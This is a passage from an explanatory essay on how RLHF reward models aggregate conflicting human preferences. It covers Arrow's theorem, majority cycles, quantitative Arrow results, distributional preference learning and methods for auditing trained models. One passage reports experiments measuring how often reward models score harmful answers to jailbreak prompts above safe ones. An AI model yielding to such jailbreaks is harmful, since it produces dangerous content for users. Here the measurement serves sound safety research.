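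A more detailed embedding can still give two responses the same score, so it can reproduce every reward that a coarser one allows. If the scores fit the data as well as possible, adding detail cannot increase the total loss. In the synthetic experiment, where longer codes contain the shorter ones, a higher total loss with longer codes must come from imperfect fitting or from errors in estimating the loss. The reward scores came from gradient descent with a shrinking step size, which may have stopped early. For direct preference optimisation, the evaluation kept the trained model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so it did not search for the best scores at each dimension. The experiments therefore support the claim that detail turns embedding loss into agreement cost better than they support the claim that hiding a conflict improves the fit.

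Training the embedding and the reward together does not guarantee a good balance either. Dong and colleagues model this as a series of rounds. Each round fits a reward, multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and draws the next comparisons from the result. The embedding error rises if the pairs that the embedding represents worst become more common. The frequency of cycles changes for a similar reason, and fitting the reward controls neither this frequency nor the embedding error. The process can settle only when every response still in use has the same reward, so the reward no longer ranks them.

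A ten-round synthetic test started from an embedding that could not distinguish any responses. The embedding loss and the total both grew, while the agreement cost rose at some dimensions and fell at others. However, each round in this model starts from the previous round's probabilities, whereas the standard objective keeps penalising distance from the original language model. Without that penalty, any difference in reward will keep moving the probabilities, even when people agree. The result is a reason for caution about repeated retraining, but it does not show that a single ordinary training run fails.

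A coarse embedding therefore removes a conflict by representing two responses identically. In Gârbacea's example, annotators split 60 to 40 between a direct answer and one with careful caveats. Suppose the embedding does not represent caveats. Both answers then get the same score, so training leaves their relative frequency as it was in the original language model, regardless of the annotators' labels about caveats. The same would happen if all the annotators preferred caveats, so unanimity can fail here as it can in linear reward models.

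Few people would object to a model that treats a response and its paraphrase as equals, but merging responses that people regard as nearly identical cannot remove a pronounced cycle. To remove a cycle with win rates of two thirds, an embedding must change at least one of those rates by a sixth. An inequality in the proofs by Dong and colleagues implies that the embedding must then merge two responses whose utilities differ by at least a third of a unit for the average person. Someone with a preference of that size would choose the better response about 58 per cent of the time, and could reasonably object to a model that treats the two as equals.

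## Meeting the conditions almost always

A developer who can't rule out troublesome profiles might still hope that they are rare. Arrow's theorem implies only that every rule fails somewhere, and few people would care about a failure on one profile in a billion. The developer would then need to know how often preferences conflict in the way that causes trouble, and what kind of rule would rarely fail.

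### How often majorities cycle

Of the 216 profiles in which Kim, Lee and Max rank three responses without ties, twelve produce a majority cycle. In six of these, they hold Condorcet's three rankings in some order, and in the other six they hold the reverse of those rankings. If each person independently picks one of the six possible rankings at random, an assumption called *impartial culture*, a majority cycle occurs 5.6 per cent of the time.

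The figure is higher for larger groups. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, give the probability that a very large group has a Condorcet winner among three options as

$$\frac{3}{4}+\frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3} \;\approx\; 0.912.$$

With three options and no ties, the lack of a Condorcet winner means that there is a cycle, so majorities cycle about 8.8 per cent of the time. Their formulas for longer lists of options give these results:

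| Number of options | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that no option beats all the others | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.1% | 31.5% |

The probability approaches 100 per cent as the list grows. With four or more options, cycles are even more common, because majorities can also cycle among the options below a Condorcet winner.

All these numbers depend on the assumption about how people choose their rankings. If each person instead picks one of Condorcet's three rankings at random, three people produce a cycle 22 per cent of the time and a very large group almost always does. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, an odd number of people never produce a cycle. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) shows that some distributions can make a Condorcet winner much less likely than impartial culture does, though some researchers had thought impartial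 culture was the worst case.

### Many responses and few annotators

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, apply this kind of calculation to RLHF. They prove that with at least three annotators who each rank $n$ responses, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The number of responses has to grow for this probability to approach one, while the number of annotators stays fixed. Dong and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about a growing pool of annotators, which is a mistake.

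Under impartial culture, the probability of a cycle rises quickly with the number of responses. If the responses are divided into separate groups of three, how a person ranks one group is independent of how they rank the others, so each group adds another chance for a cycle. With three annotators, that chance is 1 in 18 per group. The probability that none of the groups contains a cycle is about 10 per cent for 120 responses and 0.3 per cent for 300.

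By the same argument, one cycle may matter little. However many responses there are, the expected share of groups of three that cycle stays at 5.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues say that a reward model captures people's preferences only if it scores the majority's choice higher in every pair, so it fails if there is a single cycle among a thousand poor responses. They leave open how far the best reward model falls short. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, so the cycle does not affect which response should come first.

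The theorem also covers some cases where certain rankings are more likely than others. In what Liu and colleagues call the Luce model, each response has a positive weight $\lambda$. A person picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, removes it, and repeats the process with the remaining responses. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits as the list grows. The probability that a random person ranks $y_i$ above $y_j$ is then

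$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores $\log\lambda_i$ and $\log\lambda_j$. A reward model could therefore match the views of the whole population exactly. The cycles in the theorem appear because a few annotators are a noisy sample of that population. If the weights are all different and the list of responses is fixed, adding annotators makes the cycles disappear. Under impartial culture they remain, but the majorities behind them become very narrow as a share of the group.

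So the theorem applies mainly to small panels that rank long lists. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few responses. They also prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the list grows. They count this in favour of Nash learning, which mixes several responses when there is no Condorcet winner instead of always giving one. That argument also applies mainly to long lists.

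### Rules that rarely fail

Majority voting can produce cycles, but some other rule might fail much less often. Arrow's theorem by itself allows this, because it guarantees only that a rule fails on at least one profile. If twenty people rank three options at random, any particular profile has a probability of one in $6^{20}$, or about one in 3.7 quadrillion.

One rule puts A above B, B above C and A above C, but reverses any pair that all twenty people rank the other way. It satisfies IIA and unanimity, has no dictator and gives an answer for every profile. It fails social ordering on fewer than one random profile in 300,000, because twenty people rarely all agree. Anyone who asks only for a rule that almost always meets Arrow's conditions should be satisfied with it, even though it returns the order A, B, C for almost every profile.

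The mathematician Gil Kalai (not the Ehud Kalai of the earlier theorem on cardinal preferences) proved in 2002 that more balanced rules cannot give transitive results on almost all profiles unless they are close to a dictatorship. His theorem assumes three options and people who independently choose among the six strict rankings with equal probability. The rule must satisfy IIA and be equally likely to rank each pair either way, as any neutral rule is, because it treats all options alike. As Mossel (2009) states the result in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, there is a constant $K$ such that if the rule gives an intransitive result on less than a share $\varepsilon$ of profiles, it differs from some dictator's rule on less than a share $K\varepsilon$. Mossel counts as a dictator anyone whose ranking the group always copies or always reverses, so a rule close to a dictatorship either copies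 one particular person's whole ranking on nearly every randomly drawn profile or reverses it on nearly every one.

Part of the reason is easy to see. Let $X$ be 1 if the group ranks A above B and −1 otherwise. Define $Y$ in the same way for B above C, and $Z$ for C above A. The group's preferences form a cycle exactly when all three numbers are equal, so

$$P(\text{cycle}) = \tfrac14\big(1+\mathbb{E}[XY]+\mathbb{E}[YZ]+\mathbb{E}[ZX]\big).$$

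For one person's random ranking, $X$ and $Y$ are equal in two cases out of six, which makes the average of $XY$ equal to −1/3. The other two averages are also −1/3, and the cycle probability is zero. Combining several people's votes brings the averages closer to zero:

| Rule | Average of $XY$ | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one person | −0.333 | 0 |
| Majority of three people | −0.259 | 5.6% |
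| Majority of a very large group | −0.216 | 8.8% |

Under Kalai's assumptions, none of these averages can fall below −1/3, and all three equal −1/3 only if the rule copies or reverses one person's vote. *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2010) describes the more general formula Kalai used, which breaks a rule into the effects of individual voters and of groups of voters.

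Mossel extended the result to any number of options, $k \ge 3$, and to rules that favour some options over others. Suppose a rule satisfies IIA, differs from every dictator's rule on more than a share $k^2\varepsilon$ of profiles, and ranks each pair each way on at least a share $k^2\varepsilon$. Then the probability of an intransitive result is at least

$$\delta = e^{-C/\varepsilon^{21}},$$

where $C$ is a positive constant. The requirement that each pair can go either way excludes the alphabetical rule above. The bound does not depend on the number of people, so adding more of them cannot make the failures vanish. But it is extremely small: if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the exponent is $-C\times10^{42}$. Mossel says that the bound is clearly not the best possible and expects the true one to be a fixed power of $\varepsilon$.

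These theorems concern rules that always satisfy IIA and occasionally produce a cycle. A reward model's scores never produce a cycle, so anyone defending the learned rule would have to claim that it only occasionally violates IIA. But *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009) reports that if a rule always gives a transitive ranking and satisfies IIA on most profiles, it must agree with a dictator's rule on most profiles, unless it nearly always ranks some pair the same way.

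This follows from Mossel's theorem. Given a rule whose rankings are always transitive, we can build a second rule that satisfies IIA. For each pair of options, and each way that people can divide over that pair, the second rule always gives the order that the original gives more often. If the original seldom violates IIA, the two rules seldom differ, so the second is seldom intransitive. By Mossel's theorem, the second rule is then close to a dictatorship or to a rule that fixes the order of some pair. The original is too, because the two rules seldom differ.

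A Bradley–Terry fit with unrestricted scores is neither, so under impartial culture it must violate IIA at a noticeable rate. Because it ranks responses by Borda count, we can calculate that rate for three options and a very large group. Each person adds two points to the Borda gap between A and C if B is between them and one point otherwise. Suppose everyone keeps their preference between A and C but chooses a new position for B at random. The old and new gaps have a correlation of 8/9, so they have opposite signs with probability

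$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{8}{9} \;\approx\; 0.15.$$

The fitted order of A and C therefore reverses about 15 per cent of the time, although nobody has changed their mind about A and C.

The same pattern appears outside rankings. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) considers people who sort objects into categories and must leave no category empty. Suppose Kim, Lee and Max each sort three letters into two folders. Kim puts only the first letter in the second folder, Lee only the second letter, and Max only the third. A majority vote on each letter leaves the second folder empty. Filmus studies procedures that decide each object separately, as IIA requires for pairs, and assumes that people choose their classifications independently from a distribution that treats the categories alike. A procedure that almost always fills every category must either put some object in the same category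 nearly every time or almost always follow one person's classification, perhaps with the category names switched. The theorem covers every case except two objects and two categories. Reward models don't sort objects this way, but the result suggests that the difficulty comes from deciding connected questions separately rather than from anything peculiar to rankings.

### Preferences that are not random

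Mossel's theorem assumes that people's rankings are random, and real people do not choose theirs that way. The theorem allows some rankings to be more likely than others, but every ranking must be possible and exactly as likely as its reverse, so a random person must be as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, for every pair. Most prompts have some answers that nearly everyone thinks are worse than others, so the theorem does not apply to those prompts.

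The 15 per cent figure also depends on even splits. If 60 per cent of a very large population prefer A to C, and people on both sides place B at random, A will almost always stay ahead. A reversal then requires the two sides to place B differently, as in the earlier example with three colours.

Records of real votes support the reply. Of 883 three-candidate contests from ranked ballots that the Electoral Reform Society collected, 0.7 per cent had a majority cycle. In surveys of American voters between 1970 and 2004, the figure was 0.4 per cent. Both are far below the 8.8 per cent for random rankings.

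But these elections had hundreds or thousands of voters and only three candidates, whereas preference datasets often have a few judgements for each of many responses. Andrew Myers, who runs an online service for ranked voting, found cycles in 17 per cent of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300. Small groups evidently produce more cycles, so a low rate in public elections is weak evidence about a panel of five annotators. A low rate of cycles also doesn't show that a Borda-type rule rarely violates IIA, because the rule can violate IIA without a cycle, as in the colour example.

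In their study of Scottish elections, Sana and colleagues measure how large a failure is as well as whether it happens. They remove each candidate in turn, count the swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn the old ranking of the others into the new one, and divide the total by the largest number possible. The rule's stability score is one minus this fraction. A second score depends on the pair of candidates for which the fewest voters agree with the final ranking. It is one if the ranking follows every majority and zero if it reverses a unanimous preference.

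They report the figures for one election in full, the 2022 vote in Renfrewshire's Ward 2 in Scotland, which had five candidates:

| Rule | Stability score | Swaps, out of a possible 30 | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.93 | 2 | 1.00 |
| One point for each voter's top two | 0.93 | 2 | 1.00 |
| One point for each voter's top three | 0.90 | 3 | 0.75 |
| One point for first place only | 0.80 | 6 | 0.44 |
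| Single transferable vote | 0.73 | 8 | 0.44 |

An agreement score of 0.44 means that the final ranking contradicts about 69 per cent of voters on at least one pair. But all five rules put the same candidate first, and that candidate beat each of the others in a majority vote. The failures affected only the lower places, which matter little if only the winner counts but more in a council election that fills several seats.

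Across the full set, elections with more candidates tended to have higher stability scores but more conflicts with majority preferences. The Borda count performed well across the set, which is somewhat reassuring for a developer whose reward model ranks the same way, although the stability score does not test Arrow's IIA directly.

### Training a rule to satisfy the conditions

A developer could try to lower the failure rate directly by making Arrow's conditions part of the training objective, as Sana and colleagues suggest for language models. Their agreement score takes little compute because it needs only one set of rankings and the resulting order. They also give a fast procedure that always finds an order with the highest possible score. When majorities cycle, the procedure drops the narrowest ones until the rest are consistent. The stability score is harder to use because it requires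 running the rule again after each removal. Penalizing a reward model for violating IIA would require comparing the scores that training produces from different sets of labels.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained networks solely to satisfy voting conditions, and these often did better than existing rules, so the approach can work. For rankings, however, theorems of Kalai and Mossel limit this success. If a network always outputs a transitive ranking and seldom violates IIA on uniformly random profiles, it nearly copies one voter or nearly fixes the order of some options. A network that avoids both must violate IIA at some minimum rate on those profiles, however long it trains. It might violate IIA much less often on profiles where voters agree more, but its success rate then depends partly on how much agreement its designers put into the test.

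The same is true of any claim that a learned rule almost always meets the conditions. Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 1,000 prompts. On 990 of them, annotators largely agree, and changing their views about a third response never reverses how the model ranks the other two. On the other ten, which concern questions such as euthanasia, annotators split evenly and the ranking reverses 15 per cent of the time. The developer can truthfully report that the rule passes 99.85 per cent of the tests. On a test set made up only of contested questions, the same rule would pass 85 per cent.

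The failures all affect people who care about the ten contested questions, for whom the method of combining preferences matters most. Sana and colleagues note that in politics, stability and agreement with majorities, which their scores measure, can conflict with giving sizeable minorities some representation. A rule might score well on both measures while the same minority loses every time.

The failure rate is also an average over profiles, but a developer trains on only one dataset at a time. If the preferences in that dataset are among the rare bad cases, every user of the resulting model is affected until the developer retrains it.

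## Finding the choices inside a trained system

A developer who still has the labels and the training code can check whether a dataset is one of the bad cases. This suggests that even if training settles disagreements in ways nobody chose deliberately, an auditor can find those choices afterwards. An and Du describe the conditions of social choice theory as an "audit vocabulary" for learned systems, but they warn that violations can stay hidden. What an auditor can find depends mostly on what the developer makes available.

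| Test | Access needed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Change the labels on one response and retrain | Labels, training code and computing power | Whether the order of two responses depends on views of a third |
| Add a near-copy of a response and retrain | The same | Whether the order depends on which responses are in the pool |
| Remove or reweight a group of annotators and retrain | The same, plus annotators' identities | How far the group's labels move the scores |
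| Look for unanimous pairs in the wrong order | Several labels per pair, and the reward scores | Failures of unanimity on those pairs |
| Compare the ranking with the Borda and Copeland rankings | The same | Which voting rule the result resembles |
| Estimate the loss that no set of scores could remove | Many labels per pair | Conflicts that scores cannot represent |

### Retraining on changed data

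An auditor can turn the retraining thought experiment into a practical test of IIA by keeping every label that compares A with C, changing labels that involve B, and training again. The test requires retraining because a finished reward model gives A and C the same scores whatever happens to B. Changing the random seed can also reorder responses, so the auditor should first retrain several times on the original labels to see how much the scores vary by chance.

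A reward model with unrestricted scores can be checked by arithmetic instead of retraining. Suppose everyone ranks all $k$ responses, so the fit follows the Borda count. Each person gives whichever of A and C they prefer a lead of one point if the two are neighbours in their ranking, and $k-1$ points if every other response lies between them. Where people place the other responses can then decide the order of A and C whenever the share who prefer A is between $1/k$ and $(k-1)/k$. That range is between one third and two thirds for three responses, and between 10 and 90 per cent for ten.

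A real network has no such formula, so the auditor has to search for label changes that reverse the order, and the search may miss them. An and Du describe this problem in auctions run by neural networks. Developers train these networks so that bidders gain nothing by lying, and test them by searching for profitable lies. A weak search can miss lies that a stronger one would find, which makes the network look safe when it isn't. Similarly, one reversal proves that a learned rule violates IIA, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the rule satisfies it.

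The auditor can add C′, a near-copy of response C, without new annotators by giving it the same labels as C and recording an even split between the two. If A and B then swap places in the ranking, their order depends on which responses the developer sampled. The test doesn't show which pool of responses would have been right.

Removing annotators measures their influence, which can differ from their weight in the loss. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 annotators choose $y$ over $y'$, which puts $y$ 0.85 points ahead. Removing ten of the 70 reduces the lead to 0.69, while removing ten of the 30 raises it to 1.25. Removing minority labels therefore changes the lead more than twice as much, although every label has the same weight. If the developer trains on majority labels instead, removing 39 of the 70 changes nothing, but removing 41 reverses the order. Under either method, a group whose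 labels split exactly like everyone else's has no measurable influence on this pair, however many labels it supplies.

The auditor must also remove the group from every stage of training. Stanford's *Whose Preferences?*, a set of teaching slides, describes an AI assistant that learns from 5,000 conference reviewers. Direct preference optimisation starts from a reference model, and if the developer trains that model on past reviews, people who wrote more reviews have more influence on it. Deleting those reviewers' comparisons would not remove this influence. The slides suggest training a reference model for each reviewer and averaging the models with equal weight, though this makes the estimates noisier.

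### Comparing the scores with the labels

The remaining tests in the table don't require retraining. To find failures of unanimity, an auditor lists the pairs on which all the annotators agreed and checks whether the reward model scores each pair in the agreed order. The score adjustments that Nasipuri and colleagues compute can help explain a failure. If they add up to zero, some linear reward satisfies both unanimity and the majority condition, so the failure comes from how the weights were trained. If the total is positive even when the required margin between scores is very small, the features are inadequate.

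Agreement among a few annotators is weak evidence of unanimity in the population. If 90 per cent of people prefer A to B, five randomly chosen annotators will all prefer A 59 per cent of the time. In those cases, a reward model that ranks B above A contradicts a large majority, but not a unanimous preference. The test also misses pairs that nobody compared, where linear reward models are especially likely to go wrong.

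Comparing the fitted ranking with the Borda and Copeland rankings is informative only where Borda and Copeland differ. In the five-person colour example, Borda puts R first and Copeland puts B first, so a model that scores R highest behaves like Borda there. With one label per pair, both methods count the same wins and give the same ranking, so the auditor needs several labels per pair.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) made this comparison on artificial data, where everyone's utilities were known. Each option was a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility was $a$. From 0.8 upwards, it was $2a$ for half the population and 0 for the other half, so the average was still $a$. The option at 1 is best by average utility, but its Borda score is only 0.55, the same as the option at 0.45, while options just below 0.8 score almost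 0.9. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from average utility. This is good evidence about the rule in a simple setting, but with real annotators the auditor would have no utilities to compare the scores with.

The last test in the table estimates what Dong and colleagues call the agreement cost. The auditor adds up the score differences that the win rates imply around three responses. The total is zero if one set of scores fits, and about 2.08 in Condorcet's example. With ten labels per pair, the total has a standard error of about 1.2, so the auditor could easily miss the cycle. With a hundred, the standard error falls to about 0.4, which is small enough to show the cycle clearly.

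People can disagree even when the total is zero. If annotators split 60 to 40 between a direct answer and one with caveats, a score gap of about 0.41 reproduces the split exactly, so the total is zero even though 40 per cent of people don't get the answer they prefer. The test misses this conflict between a majority and a minority, the most common kind, because it finds only conflicts that a single score can't represent.

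### Disagreement in pooled labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried to detect disagreement without knowing who gave each label. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, instructions, or momentary mistakes. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most customers slightly but harms the poorer ones a great deal.

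Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, response $a$ gets an average score $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the model fits the formula

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads the probability over a fixed list of possible scores. The measure of hidden context is

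$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_a)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_a)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_a^2]},$$

the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. A low value means that much of the variation comes from something the model cannot see.

They tested it on a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half the less harmful one. Training on both halves together hides which aim each annotator had.

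| Training data | $r^2$, normal version | $r^2$, fixed-list version | Jailbreaks preferred by an ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% |

The last column shows how often an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to a jailbreak prompt, which is designed to get round a model's safety training. In both versions of the new method, $r^2$ fell when the two aims were mixed. Ranking responses by a score near the bottom of each range reduced how often harmful answers came out ahead, to 20.3 per cent in the normal version and 13.4 per cent in the fixed-list version. With this ranking, accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.4 and 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 for the ordinary model. When responses were ranked by their average score instead,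 harmful answers came out ahead 30.5 and 32.1 per cent of the time, more often than with the ordinary model.

The method therefore detected a conflict that the researchers had put there. A developer who found a low $r^2$ in new data would still have to find the cause. The two versions give quite different values on the same data, so $r^2$ is useful only for comparing datasets under one version. Random mistakes also count as hidden context. If every pair of responses splits evenly, $r^2$ is zero whether people are indifferent or strongly divided. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

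### Several orderings in one model

Later methods try to infer types of annotator instead of a range of scores. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) applied this idea to the choices of language models. They gave seven models pairs of items drawn from lists of 50 and asked which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger, and which isotope had the longer half-life. They asked each model about every pair several times, using four wordings and both orders.

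Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ranking with random errors could explain the answers. If a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. This holds whenever each item has one score and the noise has the same distribution for every item. They measured the average shortfall from this condition and compared it with what chance would produce. They rejected the single ranking in nearly all cases, and the violations remained when they held the wording and the order fixed.

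A model can fail this test and still have a single ranking. Suppose the formula for distributional preference learning holds with average scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. Then A beats B 63 per cent of the time, B beats C 92 per cent, and A beats C only 74 per cent, which fails the condition even though the averages rank the three consistently. A majority cycle is stronger evidence, because no set of averages can produce one. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

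Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. In their model, each answer comes from ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and some answers are coin tosses. They summarise the mixture by an effective number of rankings,

$$\exp\!\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k\log\pi_k\Big),$$

which is 1 if a single ranking produces every answer and 5 if five rankings are equally common. When they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture predicted the missing answers at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for the moral choices and the half-lives.

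They also applied the method to people's answers about the runaway car. The largest component, with 59 per cent of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. A second, with 26 per cent, sacrificed them to protect doctors and executives. The effective number of components was 2.57. The model Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking. It resembled the largest human component, with a correlation of 0.68, but was unrelated to the third, which had the remaining 15 per cent. An average of the human answers would have hidden the second component.

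Such a component in a language model can represent confusion as well as people's views, so it would be a mistake to assume that each one is a group of people whose views survived training. On the factual questions, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in components with 41 per cent of the weight and forty-first in the largest component, a difference that nobody's values explain. Some of the component counts are also unreliable. On the moral questions, DeepSeek's effective number was 4.89, almost the maximum of five, but in tests on artificial data the method worked well only up to four components. Chawla and colleagues accept that no independent evidence yet confirms the components and that correlated errors could produce the same pattern.

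### Exchange rates between lives

An outsider who can only put questions to a finished model can still look for the value judgements in its answers. The best-known attempt is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They showed models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world was preferable, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They fitted utilities to the answers with the same normal formula as distributional preference learning. For outcomes such as $N$ lives saved in country $X$, they then fitted the curve

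$$U_X(N) = a_X\ln N + b_X$$

and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, they reported that roughly ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, used a similar method and cited an even larger ratio from the original study, about 20 to 1 between Nigerian and American lives.

Such ratios can exaggerate a weak preference. If two countries share the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. Suppose every outcome has a standard deviation of 1. With a slope of 1, a rate of ten to one means that the model saves a life in the favoured country over one in the other about 95 per cent of the time. With a slope of 0.1, the same rate means that it does so only 56 per cent of the time. The model with the smaller slope would also save ten people over one person from the same country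 only 56 per cent of the time, so its exchange rate mostly reflects indifference to numbers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure for fitting utilities and checked that saving more members of a group received a higher utility. This check would catch a slope with the wrong sign, but not one that is too small.

Another criticism is that forcing a model to choose can produce preferences it does not show when it has a neutral option. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that GPT-4o rated lives in all the countries tested equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but rated lives in some countries above others on a four-point scale without the midpoint. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which option they preferred, and the models gave one of these answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent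 of the time.

The neutral answers don't prove that the hierarchy is an artefact, because training may have taught the model to profess equality while it would still follow the hierarchy in a decision with no neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues similarly point out that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. They also report that the largest models named their highest-utility option somewhat more than 60 per cent of the time in open-ended questions. Fitted utilities are therefore somewhat related to a model's other answers, but they are an imperfect guide to what it would do.

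The measured preference also depends on how the auditor treats unclear answers. *Mind the Gap* excludes neutral answers from its rankings, whereas *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts an unreadable answer as half a vote for each option. If a model declines to choose 80 per cent of the time and picks A the rest of the time, the first method gives a 100 per cent preference for A and the second gives 60 per cent.

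An exchange rate measures how the model values the people described in the outcomes, so even an accurate one would not show how training weighed the annotators. Training could count every annotator equally and still produce a model that favours Japanese lives, because either the annotators or the text used in earlier training favoured them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this earlier text explains why models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger.

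### Different value judgements with the same behaviour

Suppose an auditor has full access and finds that a system adds up Kim's and Lee's separately fitted rewards. In the earlier example, those rewards put $y$ ahead by 4 for Kim and behind by 1 for Lee, so $y$ wins by 3. The auditor still can't tell how the system values their welfare:

| Kim's gain | Kim's weight | Lee's loss | Lee's weight | Total |
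|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2/3 | 3 |

The first row describes a system that treats Kim and Lee equally, with Kim caring four times as much as Lee. The second row doubles Kim's weight and halves her utility scale. The third uses their true gains from the earlier example and counts each unit of Kim's welfare six times as heavily as a unit of Lee's. If the auditor rescales Kim's and Lee's utilities in the same way for every response, the three descriptions imply the same choices in every case, so the auditor can't tell them apart by using more questions, more responses or more retraining.

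An auditor can retrain the model with Kim's labels given twice the weight and see what changes, but the change would be the same under all three descriptions. The auditor could tell the descriptions apart only with a measure of Kim's and Lee's gains that doesn't come from the model, and putting those gains on a common scale already means comparing them between people.

The same requirement applies to inferring welfare weights from decisions. Suppose a system gives the last place in a clinic to Kim, who would live two years longer with treatment, rather than to Lee, who would live six years longer. If extra years of life are the right measure, and the system maximises a weighted sum of them, it gives a year of Kim's life at least three times the weight of a year of Lee's. If Kim would gain six years and Lee two, the same decision would show only that Kim's weight is at least a third of Lee's.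 Many such decisions could narrow the range considerably. But this works because a doctor can estimate the years gained separately from the decision, and developers rarely have a similar estimate of what each person would gain when two people disagree about the tone of an email.

The final language model also obscures the reward. In the 70–30 example, $y$ has the higher reward by 0.85 points. If the original model produced $y'$ four times as often as $y$ and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model still produces $y'$ in 63 per cent of the cases where it gives one of the two. Someone who looked only at its answers would wrongly conclude that annotators preferred $y'$.

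An auditor with the model from before and after this stage can correct for the starting point by finding the responses whose probability rose by the largest factor. Halpern and colleagues show that, in the ideal solution, these responses have the highest Borda scores. The test needs no labels, and anyone can compute both models' probabilities for each response if the developer releases the models. It assumes that training reached the ideal solution and that no other stage came between the two models.

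### From a rule to someone responsible

It takes different evidence to identify the rule a system applies, to identify the value judgement behind it, and to hold someone to account for it. The evidence that rules can be identified is fairly strong in controlled experiments, where researchers have the labels and the code. They have shown that a standard fit follows the Borda count, that near-copies of an option change its output, and that mixing two aims leaves a measurable trace. Experiments on finished language models provide evidence about the models' answers, but much less about the rule that produced them.

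Audits provide weaker evidence of value judgements. An audit can show that the method gives each label one vote, or that a group's preferences have little effect on the scores, but it can't establish that the developer thinks this group's welfare matters less. The same scores could result from a belief that the group cares less, or from a default setting that nobody considered.

Even before that question is settled, a company can be answerable for using a default setting, just as an employer can be answerable for a hiring test that nobody examined. But someone has to know which settings the company used, and the system's behaviour alone won't reveal them. The Stanford slides recommend that developers record each decision together with what it prioritises, what it sacrifices, and who gains and loses. In the slides' example, a developer weights people by how much data they supplied. The developer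 records that this favours statistical efficiency over equal influence, benefits prolific annotators and harms the rest, and that minimum quotas could reduce the harm. Such a record gives people something specific to challenge, as would publishing the voting rule, which Mishra proposes.

The slides also call for logs that outsiders can verify, since a developer could describe its method inaccurately. Because logs of who said what raise privacy problems, the slides suggest combining the data before sharing it. An outsider could not then remove one group's data and retrain. The auditor could instead specify the change, such as giving every annotator equal total weight, and the developer could run the training and return only the new scores. The auditor would still need a way to check that the developer ran the training as specified.
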